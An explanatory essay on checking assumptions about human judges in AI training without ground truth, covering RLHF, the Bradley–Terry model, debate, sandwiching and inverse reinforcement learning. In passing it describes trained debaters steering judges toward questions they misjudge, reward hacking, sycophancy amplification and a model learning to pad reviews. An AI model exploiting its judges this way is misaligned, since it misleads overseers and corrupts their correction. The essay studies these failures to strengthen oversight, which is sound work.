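# Validating modelling assumptions about human judgement when no ground truth exists

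## What a training protocol assumes about its judges, and why no answer key can check it

In AI training, a modelling assumption is a statement about how people, instruments or simulators behave that must be true for the training method to work. Many concern judges, the people or AI models standing in for people whose verdicts on a system's answers determine what the system learns. For example, a developer might assume that judges are wrong on at most one question in fifty. The usual way to check such a figure is to compare the judges' verdicts with ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the judges. But developers increasingly want human judgement on questions for which nobody has such answers, so they can't check the figure this way.

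### How verdicts become a training signal

A language model first learns from a large body of text and is then trained further to shape its behaviour. The best-known method for this further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more answers to a request, and a judge says which is better. Developers gather many such comparisons and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Judges see only a small share of the scored answers, so if the reward model has learned one of their habits, such as a liking for long answers, that habit also affects training on many answers no judge has seen.

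The judge can also be a language model, as in constitutional AI, where the model does the comparing guided by a written list of principles. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, points out that each step introduces a proxy, since the judging model stands in for the values people care about and the reward model then imitates the judging model. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the move to automated judges to cost and variability, and adds that human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks to provide a good signal. People still write the principles and decide that the judging model's verdicts are good enough to train on. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage, from curating data to auditing the finished system.

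Developers don't need judges for some tasks, because a computer can test a program or check a formal proof. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count such automatic checks among the main causes of recent progress, but they also describe a task that no automatic test fully covers, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes dozens of choices that nobody specified in advance. It could, for instance, compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly.

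### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) framed the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds and conducts research on scalable oversight, and its *Cognitive Science* agenda describes the general idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

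Debate is one such method, proposed in 2018 by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue opposing sides, and a judge decides. Each debater has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's case, so the dispute should narrow until a person can settle it.

Suppose a laboratory wants to train an AI system to review research plans and say whether they are sound. It trains the system by debate, with one copy, Alice, defending a plan for a trial of a new tutoring programme and another copy, Bob, attacking it. Bob says that pupils who sign up for tutoring are keener than average and would have improved anyway. Alice answers that the pupils in the control group also signed up, and were then randomly assigned to a waiting list. After a few more exchanges, the final question is whether this control group rules out Bob's explanation. The judges answer yes or no,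 and their answer decides which debater receives the reward. None of the judges has read the sixty-page plan. The laboratory assumes that its judges err on at most 2% of these final questions.

Li and colleagues use a calculation to show why so small a question might be enough. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical choice is justified because most published papers in the field support it, and says that two thirds do. If there is no such majority, at most half of the papers support it, so she must have misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one paper at random from the two thirds on her list. His chance of picking a false entry is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4. If reaching the final question takes three such steps, the chance is at least 1/64 per debate, and 200 repetitions would expose a false claim about 96% of the time. If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out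 of 99, a single false entry would overturn her majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win outright by showing that her argument is that fragile.

The calculation depends on the judge recognising the false entry as false when shown it. Theoretical work on debate does not examine that step. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that the debaters and the protocol can query but not inspect. The mathematics then guarantees that the outcome of the debate agrees with what the oracle's answers imply, but not that those answers are true. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the result that first made debate attractive, which is that a judge who can handle only problems a computer solves quickly could referee debates about any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. That result also does not account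 for a judge who misreads the last step.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. A post of the same title presenting the work lists "good human input" among the requirements, meaning that human inputs, or simulations of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough over the relevant distribution of questions that judges see.

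We have so far learned little from debate experiments about whether that requirement holds on the questions debate is meant for, because researchers run them on questions whose answers they can check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a system trained by debate before a model judge kept its peak accuracy, whereas without debate accuracy fell as training continued. Measuring this required knowing the right answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used code and logic puzzles and found that debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. They warn that their result is not evidence about fuzzier domains without further validation.

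### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Whether adding judges reduces error depends on the kind of error. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably when one repeats a measurement. Its expected value is generally taken to be zero, so averaging reduces it. Systematic error is the remaining component, which recurs in the same direction and survives averaging. The JCGM measures random error from the average of infinitely many repetitions, not from the true value. Asking judges the same question repeatedly can therefore show how much their answers scatter without any ground truth, but it can't show how far the centre of that scatter is from the truth.

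In the laboratory's case, suppose that on most final questions each judge is right with probability 0.8, and that their slips, such as misreading a sentence or losing attention, are independent. Suppose also that most judges share the misconception that a large enough control group removes the problem of keen volunteers. In fact, if the volunteers are all in one group, enlarging the control group only makes the estimate of the wrong difference more precise. On questions that depend on this point, each judge is right with probability 0.3. The laboratory takes a majority vote.

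| Share of verdicts that are right | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final questions | 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| Questions about large control groups | 30% | 21.6% | 7.8% |

The panel of eleven nearly eliminates error on the ordinary questions but increases it on the questions about large control groups, because its vote reflects the misconception more often than any single judge's answers did.

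AISI lists several sources of systematic error in human judgement, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol, and they warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors.

### The assumption in symbols

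*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) states the assumption in a form that can be disputed. Let X be the set of questions and Y the set of answers. The paper models the judges as an oracle H that takes a question from X and returns a probability distribution over Y, because people may answer differently when asked the same question twice. A procedure M consults H. M is typically a tree that splits the original question into smaller ones, splits those again, and puts the smallest to the judges. Running M in full would give a safe answer but take too much work, and debate is a way to skip most of the tree.

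For this to work, M has to give safe answers even though the H it consults makes mistakes. M can overcome noise by repeating its questions enough times, but it can overcome a systematic error only by finding different questions that avoid it, which Irving concedes is demanding. If a tree has 50 final questions, each with an independent 2% chance of a wrong answer, a procedure that needs every answer to be right would fail about 64% of the time.

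So he adds an explicit assumption about people, which he labels claim G: the judges do not make too many errors, though nobody knows where the errors are. Formally,

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\,H \text{ is wrong on } x\,\big]\le \varepsilon .$$

Here μ is a distribution over questions, which describes how often each kind comes up. The error bound ε is the largest share of questions that judges are assumed to get wrong. For the laboratory, ε is 0.02.

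A single number does not distinguish between kinds of human error. In a comment under the post, Roger Dearnaley objected that human error needs a much richer theory, because some causes of mistakes, such as tiredness, produce mostly random errors, whereas a manipulated judge errs in a direction that someone else has chosen. The bound covers both, since it counts wrong answers whatever their cause, but it counts them relative to μ, and manipulation can change which questions come up.

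Irving distinguishes two distributions that μ might stand for. The natural distribution is the mix of questions people ordinarily meet, and the induced distribution is the mix that reaches the judges once the debaters have trained and play well. Suppose that questions about large control groups make up 1 in 200 of the natural distribution. Panels of eleven then have an overall error rate of about 1.6%, and the laboratory's assumption easily holds. But if training has taught the debaters that this topic wins arguments, and 3 in 10 of the final questions depend on it, the same panels, no less competent, would be wrong about 28% of the time.

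A developer can observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but the natural distribution may be unknown. Knowing which questions come up under either distribution does not establish how many of them the judges get wrong, so claim G remains an assumption.

### Wei Dai's objection

Irving wanted assumptions about people that are sensible in advance, testable by experiment, and useful to theorists. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how such assumptions could be tested. He wrote that for many of the questions one would put to the judges, there is no source of true answers to compare with theirs, so he did not see how an experiment could verify ε.

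The objection is correct as a point about marking. Suppose the laboratory's judges said yes to 640 of 1,000 final questions. They could have erred 20 times or 200 times and still produced that record. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which of the 640 answers should have been no.

Research on human judges has the same problem when it selects questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reviewed more than forty candidate question sets for a study of how well people and models oversee AI. They kept only sets whose labels were at least 90% accurate and supported by experts or curated answer keys. On the 3,957 items that remained, the plurality answer of three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time. The laboratory should not apply the 37.5% error rate to its own case, because the researchers deliberately picked tasks on which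 both people and models make mistakes. The filter should worry the laboratory more, because it excluded questions without a reliable answer, and an answer key that may be wrong on one item in ten is too coarse to confirm a bound of 2%.

Irving replied that spending more on better answers can give some information about ε where μ is known, and that developers can tune ε according to how much error tolerance a system can have while still making progress. Neither reply provides the missing answer key, and he did not claim that either does.

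### Three reasons an answer key may be missing

How serious the objection is depends on why there is no answer key. AISI's agenda starts from outputs that have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can discern it immediately. That covers many final questions, though not all.

Often the answer exists, and the only obstacles to finding it are money and time. Given a month and the full plan, several statisticians could settle whether the waiting-list control group rules out volunteers' keenness as an explanation. The laboratory cannot afford such a review for every debate, but it could afford one for a sample and use the results to estimate ε, which has a definite value in these cases.

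Other questions have answers that researchers cannot obtain. Suppose the plan under review describes a safety test for a new AI model, and the final question is whether a model that passes will behave well once in use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that settling this would require observing whether the deployed model does something harmful, and researchers cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. They contrast this with physics, where most nineteenth-century physicists believed that an aether carried light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. A field that cannot run the decisive experiment may keep a false assumption indefinitely, and its experts will go on approving work that relies on it. In such a field ε still has a definite value, but researchers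 cannot get the answers they need to count the errors, however large their budget.

Some questions may also have no single right answer, such as whether the knowledge a trial would yield is worth the risk to its participants. Informed and careful judges may never agree on this, and Voudouris and colleagues name plural and contested values as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The ratings themselves can also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that rater inconsistency was systematic and directional, and that removing only the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for nearly one prompt in five. If the verdict depends that much on which raters are included, "the judges are wrong on at most 2% of questions" has no clear meaning until someone decides whose considered view counts as right, and that choice is partly political.

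Reviews of research plans will raise all three sorts of question, sometimes within one debate. The laboratory's 2% can be measured for questions about the control groups but not for questions about the safety test. The laboratory has yet to say what would count as a mistake on questions about the ethics of the trial.

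## State the assumption and find which parts of it data could refute

The laboratory's 2% bound combines several claims, and Wei Dai's objection applies to some more than others. Some claims about judges imply patterns in their verdicts, which the laboratory can check without knowing any right answers. Other claims could be false without changing the verdicts, so collecting more verdicts to test them would waste money.

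Training from comparisons is the clearest worked case because researchers have written out its assumptions in full. Suppose that before the debate stage the laboratory uses RLHF to teach its system to write reviews of research plans, with judges picking the better of two reviews of the same plan. To treat the reward model's score as a measure of quality, the laboratory must assume four things. First, a judge who sees the same pair twice may pick differently, and this variation follows a known random pattern. Second, each review has a score for the judge, and the gap between two scores determines how often she picks one over the other. Third, nothing irrelevant, such as length, adds to a review's score. Fourth, the reviews that judges prefer are better, meaning they find the flaws a plan has and don't invent others.

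### The Bradley–Terry model and a test it can fail

Reward models usually express the claims about noise and scores through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the basis of the most common training objective. Write $r_A$ for the score of review A. The probability that a judge picks A over B is then

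$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} .$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a wider gap brings the probability closer to 100%. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}=r_A-r_B .$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of A beating B. Because $r_A-r_C$ is the sum of $r_A-r_B$ and $r_B-r_C$, log-odds must add along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A must beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time.

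Suppose real judges pick A over C only 80% of the time. With 40 comparisons of each pair, the observed log-odds differ from the predicted value by about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 400 comparisons of each pair, the difference is about 3.9 standard errors, and the laboratory should reject the model.

Testing the exact shape of the noise takes far more data. In the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, judges' impressions vary according to a bell curve. Under that model, the same two 75% results imply that A beats C about 91% of the time. Telling 91% from 90% would take more than 5,000 comparisons of each pair. The laboratory can probably skip this test, since the three reviews rank in the same order under both curves.

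Cycles are a more serious failure. Judges might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is more thorough, and C to A because it catches an error that A missed. No set of scores can reproduce this, since $r_A$ would have to be larger than itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also attributes cycles in human preferences to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

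A failed test does not show which claim is false. Suppose half the judges pick A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, while the other half make each of these picks 55% of the time. Each judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. When the laboratory pools their picks, A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, but A beats C only 80% of the time, rather than the 90% the formula predicts. The false claim is that all judges share the same scores. The laboratory can discover this if it recorded who made each pick. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that, without such records, researchers cannot identify the mix of judges from pairwise comparisons and need rankings of three or more answers.

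*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which it matters that the formula is somewhat wrong. Two of four answers have a trait and two lack it. Measured by average log-odds, judges favour the trait, mainly because one answer with it beats one without it 98% of the time. Yet the fitted scores are lower on average for the answers with the trait. These answers lose the other three pairings, and they win only about 48% of the time when pairings are weighted by how often the model writes each answer. The fit is sensitive to how often an answer wins overall. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites the general result that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival placed below it on each ballot. A 98% win rate therefore adds little more to the tally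 than an 80% one, although its log-odds are almost three times as large.

Neither way of adding up the picks is neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that a score from pooled comparisons depends on how developers sampled the pairs and which loss function they chose, as well as on what the evaluators prefer.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a preprint, goes further and claims that even the smallest departure from the formula changes how much data a developer needs. The number of comparisons for n answers would grow roughly with n² instead of n log n. For 1,000 answers, that is a million comparisons instead of about 7,000, ignoring the other factors in both expressions. The claim is about growth as n becomes large, with pairs picked at random, and *The Deterministic Horizon* denies that RLHF becomes useless as a result, so the laboratory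 should not plan its budget around this claim.

### A perfect fit with a bias inside

Suppose the judges' picks pass every test. Three reviews of the same plan differ in length, and each extra page adds 1.6 to a review's score whatever the page contains. The table gives each review's quality and length bonus relative to review C.

| Review | Pages | Quality | Length bonus | Score the judges act on |
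|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| B | 2 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these scores, A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, exactly as Bradley–Terry requires. But C is the best review and A is the worst, and judges without the bonus would pick C over A 73% of the time. The laboratory sees only the picks, which depend on the last column, so even a million more comparisons would confirm the fit without revealing the bonus, and the laboratory's system would learn to write long reviews.

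Any habit that adds a fixed amount to a score can go undetected in this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions labellers who prefer longer responses because they appear more helpful, and others who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Longer reviews may win because they find more flaws, so a correlation between length and success would not show that judges favour length itself. To test for that bias, the laboratory needs a further assumption, such as that a page of restatement adds no value to a review. It could then pad one review with such a page and ask judges to compare the two versions. If the assumption holds, unbiased judges should pick the longer version no more than half the time, whereas judges with the bonus in the table would pick it 83% of the time. Restatement might help a tired reader, but the assumption that this page adds nothing is still much easier to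 defend than a claim about the quality of whole reviews.

The laboratory can correct for a bias once it has measured it. Irving similarly limits claim G to errors in unknown places and hopes other means can deal with errors in known places. But a padding test finds only a bias that someone thought to look for.

Comparisons also can't determine the overall level of the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the score of every review of one plan doesn't change the predicted picks, because the gaps between the scores stay the same. If every review of a difficult plan misses its fatal flaw, the picks among them can therefore fit the formula perfectly even though the winning review is useless.

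### Three judges with the same record

The judges in the table may care only about quality, with length distorting their choices, or they may value length and choose accurately. Their picks would be the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how far this ambiguity extends.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The behaviour is a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer's task is to work back from π to p and R. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so more observation cannot help.

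Take a judge who always picks the review that finds more real flaws. She may value finding flaws and choose rationally. She may value missing them and be anti-rational, always picking the review she values least. Or she may value nothing at all and have a planner that produces these picks whatever the reward. In symbols, the three pairs are

$$(p,\,R),\qquad(-p,\,-R),\qquad(p_\pi,\,0),$$

where −p is the planner that treats any reward function as if it were its negative. Two reversals cancel, so −p applied to −R gives π again. The planner $p_\pi$ ignores its input and always returns π. For the rational pair, Armstrong and Mindermann use a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which makes any behaviour at all come out as rational.

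Every other reward function also fits the behaviour under some planner. Whatever an AI system does on the judge's behalf, its shortfall under at least one of these reward functions is at least half of the largest shortfall possible. Asking the judge what she wants does not solve the problem, because her reply is also behaviour that has to be explained.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably single out a sensible account of the judge. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than a bare description of it. The indifferent judge is barely more complex than that, because her planner is the bare description plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The rational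 judge, with a reward built to fit her behaviour, needs only a few more lines. If we wrote down a sensible account of a real person, its reversed twin would need little more than two extra minus signs.

The sensible account is probably longer than these degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias and its strength, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last step informally and present it as a conjecture. The proofs also depend on measuring length in a programming language that expresses basic operations briefly, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character.

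The laboratory's confidence that its judges want good reviews therefore comes from something other than their picks, though none of this is a reason to suspect them of wanting bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call what the picks don't supply "normative assumptions", and point out that people who agree about one another's motives must already share some. In practice the laboratory will have more trouble with milder cases, where it has to decide which of a judge's habits are mistakes and which express her values. It is better placed on questions of fact because, for example, whether a control group rules out volunteers' keenness as an explanation does not depend on what any judge wants.

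### Learning the biases under extra assumptions

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how much an observer has to assume. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the anti-rational reading, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

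They tested these ideas on simulated agents moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward, and each type also had a noisy version. A neural network learned how the agents planned and what their rewards were. The researchers then acted on the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available reward this earned.

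Treating every agent as a perfect planner earned 67% on average. Treating every agent as noisily rational, meaning it takes better actions more often, earned 80%. Learning the planner earned 90% when the researchers knew the rewards in some tasks, and 86% when the network began as a near-optimal planner. Learning the planner with neither assumption earned 3%.

Yet that last version was best at predicting what the agents would do. For the perfect planner, it predicted 72% of moves in new grids, against 64% for the version that began near-optimal. If Shah and colleagues had chosen a method by predictive accuracy, as a developer with no access to the true rewards might, they would have picked the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

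The results come from simulations, in which the researchers could look up the true rewards. Learning the planner also lowered performance. For the perfect planner, an exact planning method earned 98%, while the neural network earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concede that it is a strong assumption that people plan the same way everywhere, since they probably have different biases in different kinds of task. In place of known rewards, the laboratory could use a set of plans whose flaws it already knows, but it would have to assume that judges treat other plans the same way.

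A bias can even be informative if the observer understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person steers away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their route doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

### How wrong the description of judges can be

Every description of human judges will be wrong in some respect, so the laboratory also needs to know how much error it can tolerate. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2024) study this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They distinguish ambiguity, where several reward functions fit the behaviour even under a correct description of the person, from misspecification,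 where the description is wrong.

Skalse and Abate's earlier results are partly reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an observer who assumes noisy rationality still correctly identifies the best course of action, even if the noise doesn't follow the assumed pattern, as long as the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best ones most often. An observer who assumes that the person always acts optimally has no such guarantee when that assumption is wrong. If the observer needs the person's full ranking of courses of action, not only the best one, then even under noisy rationality the only harmless mistake is about the overall amount of noise.

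Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured the size of the errors and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. For the standard noisy models, even an arbitrarily small departure from the assumed behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This can happen when a judge is nearly indifferent between two options. If the judge picks A over C 51% of the time but is modelled as doing so 49% of the time, that two-percentage-point error reverses the inferred preference.

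Tasks with several steps add another source of error. Observers usually assume a discount factor γ, which fixes how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function of the situation, does not change the person's behaviour, because the additions cancel along the route apart from an amount fixed by the starting point. But if the true factor is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, a remainder of size 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left at every step. Φ can be as large as we like, so the remainder can be much larger than the real reward.

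These worst-case results show that badly wrong reward functions can fit the behaviour, but not how often a learning algorithm would choose one. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might remove the bad ones, provided the true one stays in. They also report that in the experiments in *Human irrationality*, inferred rewards became more accurate as the description of the person became more accurate. When the laboratory's judges compare two finished reviews, near ties are the main concern because there is no delay to discount. The discount factor matters if judges evaluate an AI agent's work on a long research project step by step.

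### Rival rules of choice, and judges trained to follow one

Researchers also disagree about what judges respond to when the work has several steps. The usual assumption is that they respond to partial return, the sum of the rewards within the part of the work they see. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret instead, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones. They illustrate the difference with one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of the car scraping the wall and escaping. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the car hits the wall, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

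Such cases let data decide between the rules. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two clips both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return rule predicts an even split. One clip contains only optimal moves and so has no regret, while the other has a regret of 4, so the regret rule predicts that people will pick the optimal clip about 98% of the time. When Knox and colleagues collected real choices in a grid-world game, the regret rule predicted them better. They could compare the rules because they had set the game's rewards themselves. A developer who doesn't know the rewards could often make either rule fit the choices by adjusting the assumed rewards. If judges choose by regret while the developer assumes partial return, the fitted scores describe how each action compares with the best one available, and the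 developer would mistake them for the reward.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret rule itself assumes people recognise good decisions. This is least likely to hold on tasks where people lack expertise, and those are the tasks for which the laboratory needs scalable oversight.

A developer can train judges to fit an assumed model instead of looking for one that already fits them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of doing this. Showing people the partial return or regret of each clip brought their choices close to the intended rule, but the developer must already know the rewards to do this. Teaching people the rule worked about as well. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some rules and settings. In a follow-up experiment, people who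 had learned one of the rules did not conform to it at all in a new domain, possibly because the task was too tiring.

Training of this kind can make judges follow the choice rule, and the laboratory could check that it had worked. It would not correct a judge's mistaken view of what makes a review good. A judge who believes that a large control group solves the problem of keen volunteers can follow the rule faithfully and make picks that are consistent with one another but wrong. A pick may also not express what the judge prefers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators overrode their own judgements because they believed their answers would shape a learning system.

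### Sorting the laboratory's assumptions

The table sorts the claims behind the laboratory's comparisons and behind its 2% bound on final questions.

| Claim | Can data refute it? | What would refute it, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Each review has one score, and the gap between scores fixes how often judges pick it | Yes | Log-odds that do not add, or cycles |
| All judges share the same scores | Yes | Picks that differ between judges, if the laboratory recorded who made them |
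| Judges are consistent enough for a 2% error rate | Yes | Contradictory answers on more than 4% of repeated final questions, since one answer in each such pair must be wrong |
| Length adds nothing to a review's score | Only with an added assumption | A preference for padded reviews, if padding has no value |
| Judges respond to partial return on work with several steps | Only with an added assumption | Choices that fit regret better, if judges adopt the rewards that the researchers set |
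| The reviews that judges prefer find more real flaws | Only with an added assumption | Poor picks on plans with known flaws, if judges treat other plans the same way |
| Judges err on at most 2% of final questions about control groups | Only with an added assumption | Disagreement with statisticians who had a month and the full plan, if the statisticians are right |
| Judges want sound reviews and choose accordingly | No | An anti-rational or indifferent judge would make the same picks |
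| Judges err on at most 2% of final questions about whether a model that passes the safety test will behave well | No | Researchers cannot safely obtain the answers |
| Judges are right about how much risk to participants is acceptable | No | Nobody has settled what would count as a mistake |

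## Test judges on questions whose answers only the experimenter knows

The laboratory can measure its judges' error rate directly on questions it already has the right answers to. It withholds the answers from the judges, collects verdicts as it would during training, and counts the mistakes. For example, it might run debates about plans that statisticians have already reviewed at length, then compare the judges' verdicts on the final questions with the statisticians' findings.

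The test needs questions that the experimenter can answer but the judges can't answer unaided. If the judges could, we would learn little from a good score about how they perform when an AI system supplies most of what they know.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a design of this kind in 2021. It is called sandwiching because researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can, without knowing when to trust it and without help from the experts. The experts then mark the results. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and try again, hoping to find one that would work the first time on tasks for which no experts exist.

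*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reports an early, simplified trial. Four people chatted with a model while answering 100 exam questions, and another four did the same with 100 questions about long stories they had only five minutes to read. On the exam questions, people alone were right 57% of the time, the model at its best 66%, and people using the model 75%. On the story questions, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

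The researchers marked answers against an existing key instead of using experts, and they told participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do in real use. They also excluded the best participant on each task, who had scored 84% and 89% respectively without the model. People who score that high alone are hardly non-experts, but excluding them makes it harder to notice when the model's help adds nothing. Even when the participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the questions about stories.

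Recchia and colleagues later reexamined the transcripts and found a less impressive explanation for part of the gain. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and participants did best when they had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they already knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the strategy could still produce a large gain. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of questions, whether or not she knows the answer. If she guesses among four options on the rest, she scores 47.5% alone. If she defers to the model on the rest, she scores 79%, which beats both her own score and the model's, even though she catches none of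 the model's errors on questions she couldn't already answer. Once the model knows everything she knows, the strategy gives the same score as the model alone.

The same researchers then ran their own test with 106 freelancers and 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, spent about 20 minutes checking it online, and gave a verdict. Half also received a list of lines of research suggested by the model. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all of them without checking would have done at least as well. Checking also raised participants' confidence in the wrong answers, apparently because many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. Researchers who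 run a hidden-answer test should therefore always report the score a participant would get by accepting every answer.

### Experiments on debate

Early debate studies kept judges from knowing the answers by hiding a text from them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited mostly student debaters to read a science-fiction story and argue for rival answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations. In a comparison setup called consultancy, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the students, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy. But in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*,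 Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate between AI models did help human judges, who were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, with models as both debaters and judges, and debate again outperformed consultancy.

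A judge who hasn't read a story has an unusual handicap, because one quotation may remove it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than better checking. Consultancy is also a weak baseline, since a real AI adviser would argue for the wrong answer much less than half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than people given a leading model's own answer and its argument for it.

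Two recent studies used judges who lacked knowledge of a subject, not just access to a text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerns whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each arguing for one statement. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about the topic, so they could observe both corrections and new mistakes.

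Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages match 38 and 53 right answers out of 92. Chance would not easily produce an improvement of that size, but 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement on the same topic as the debate they had read. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is compatible with no benefit.

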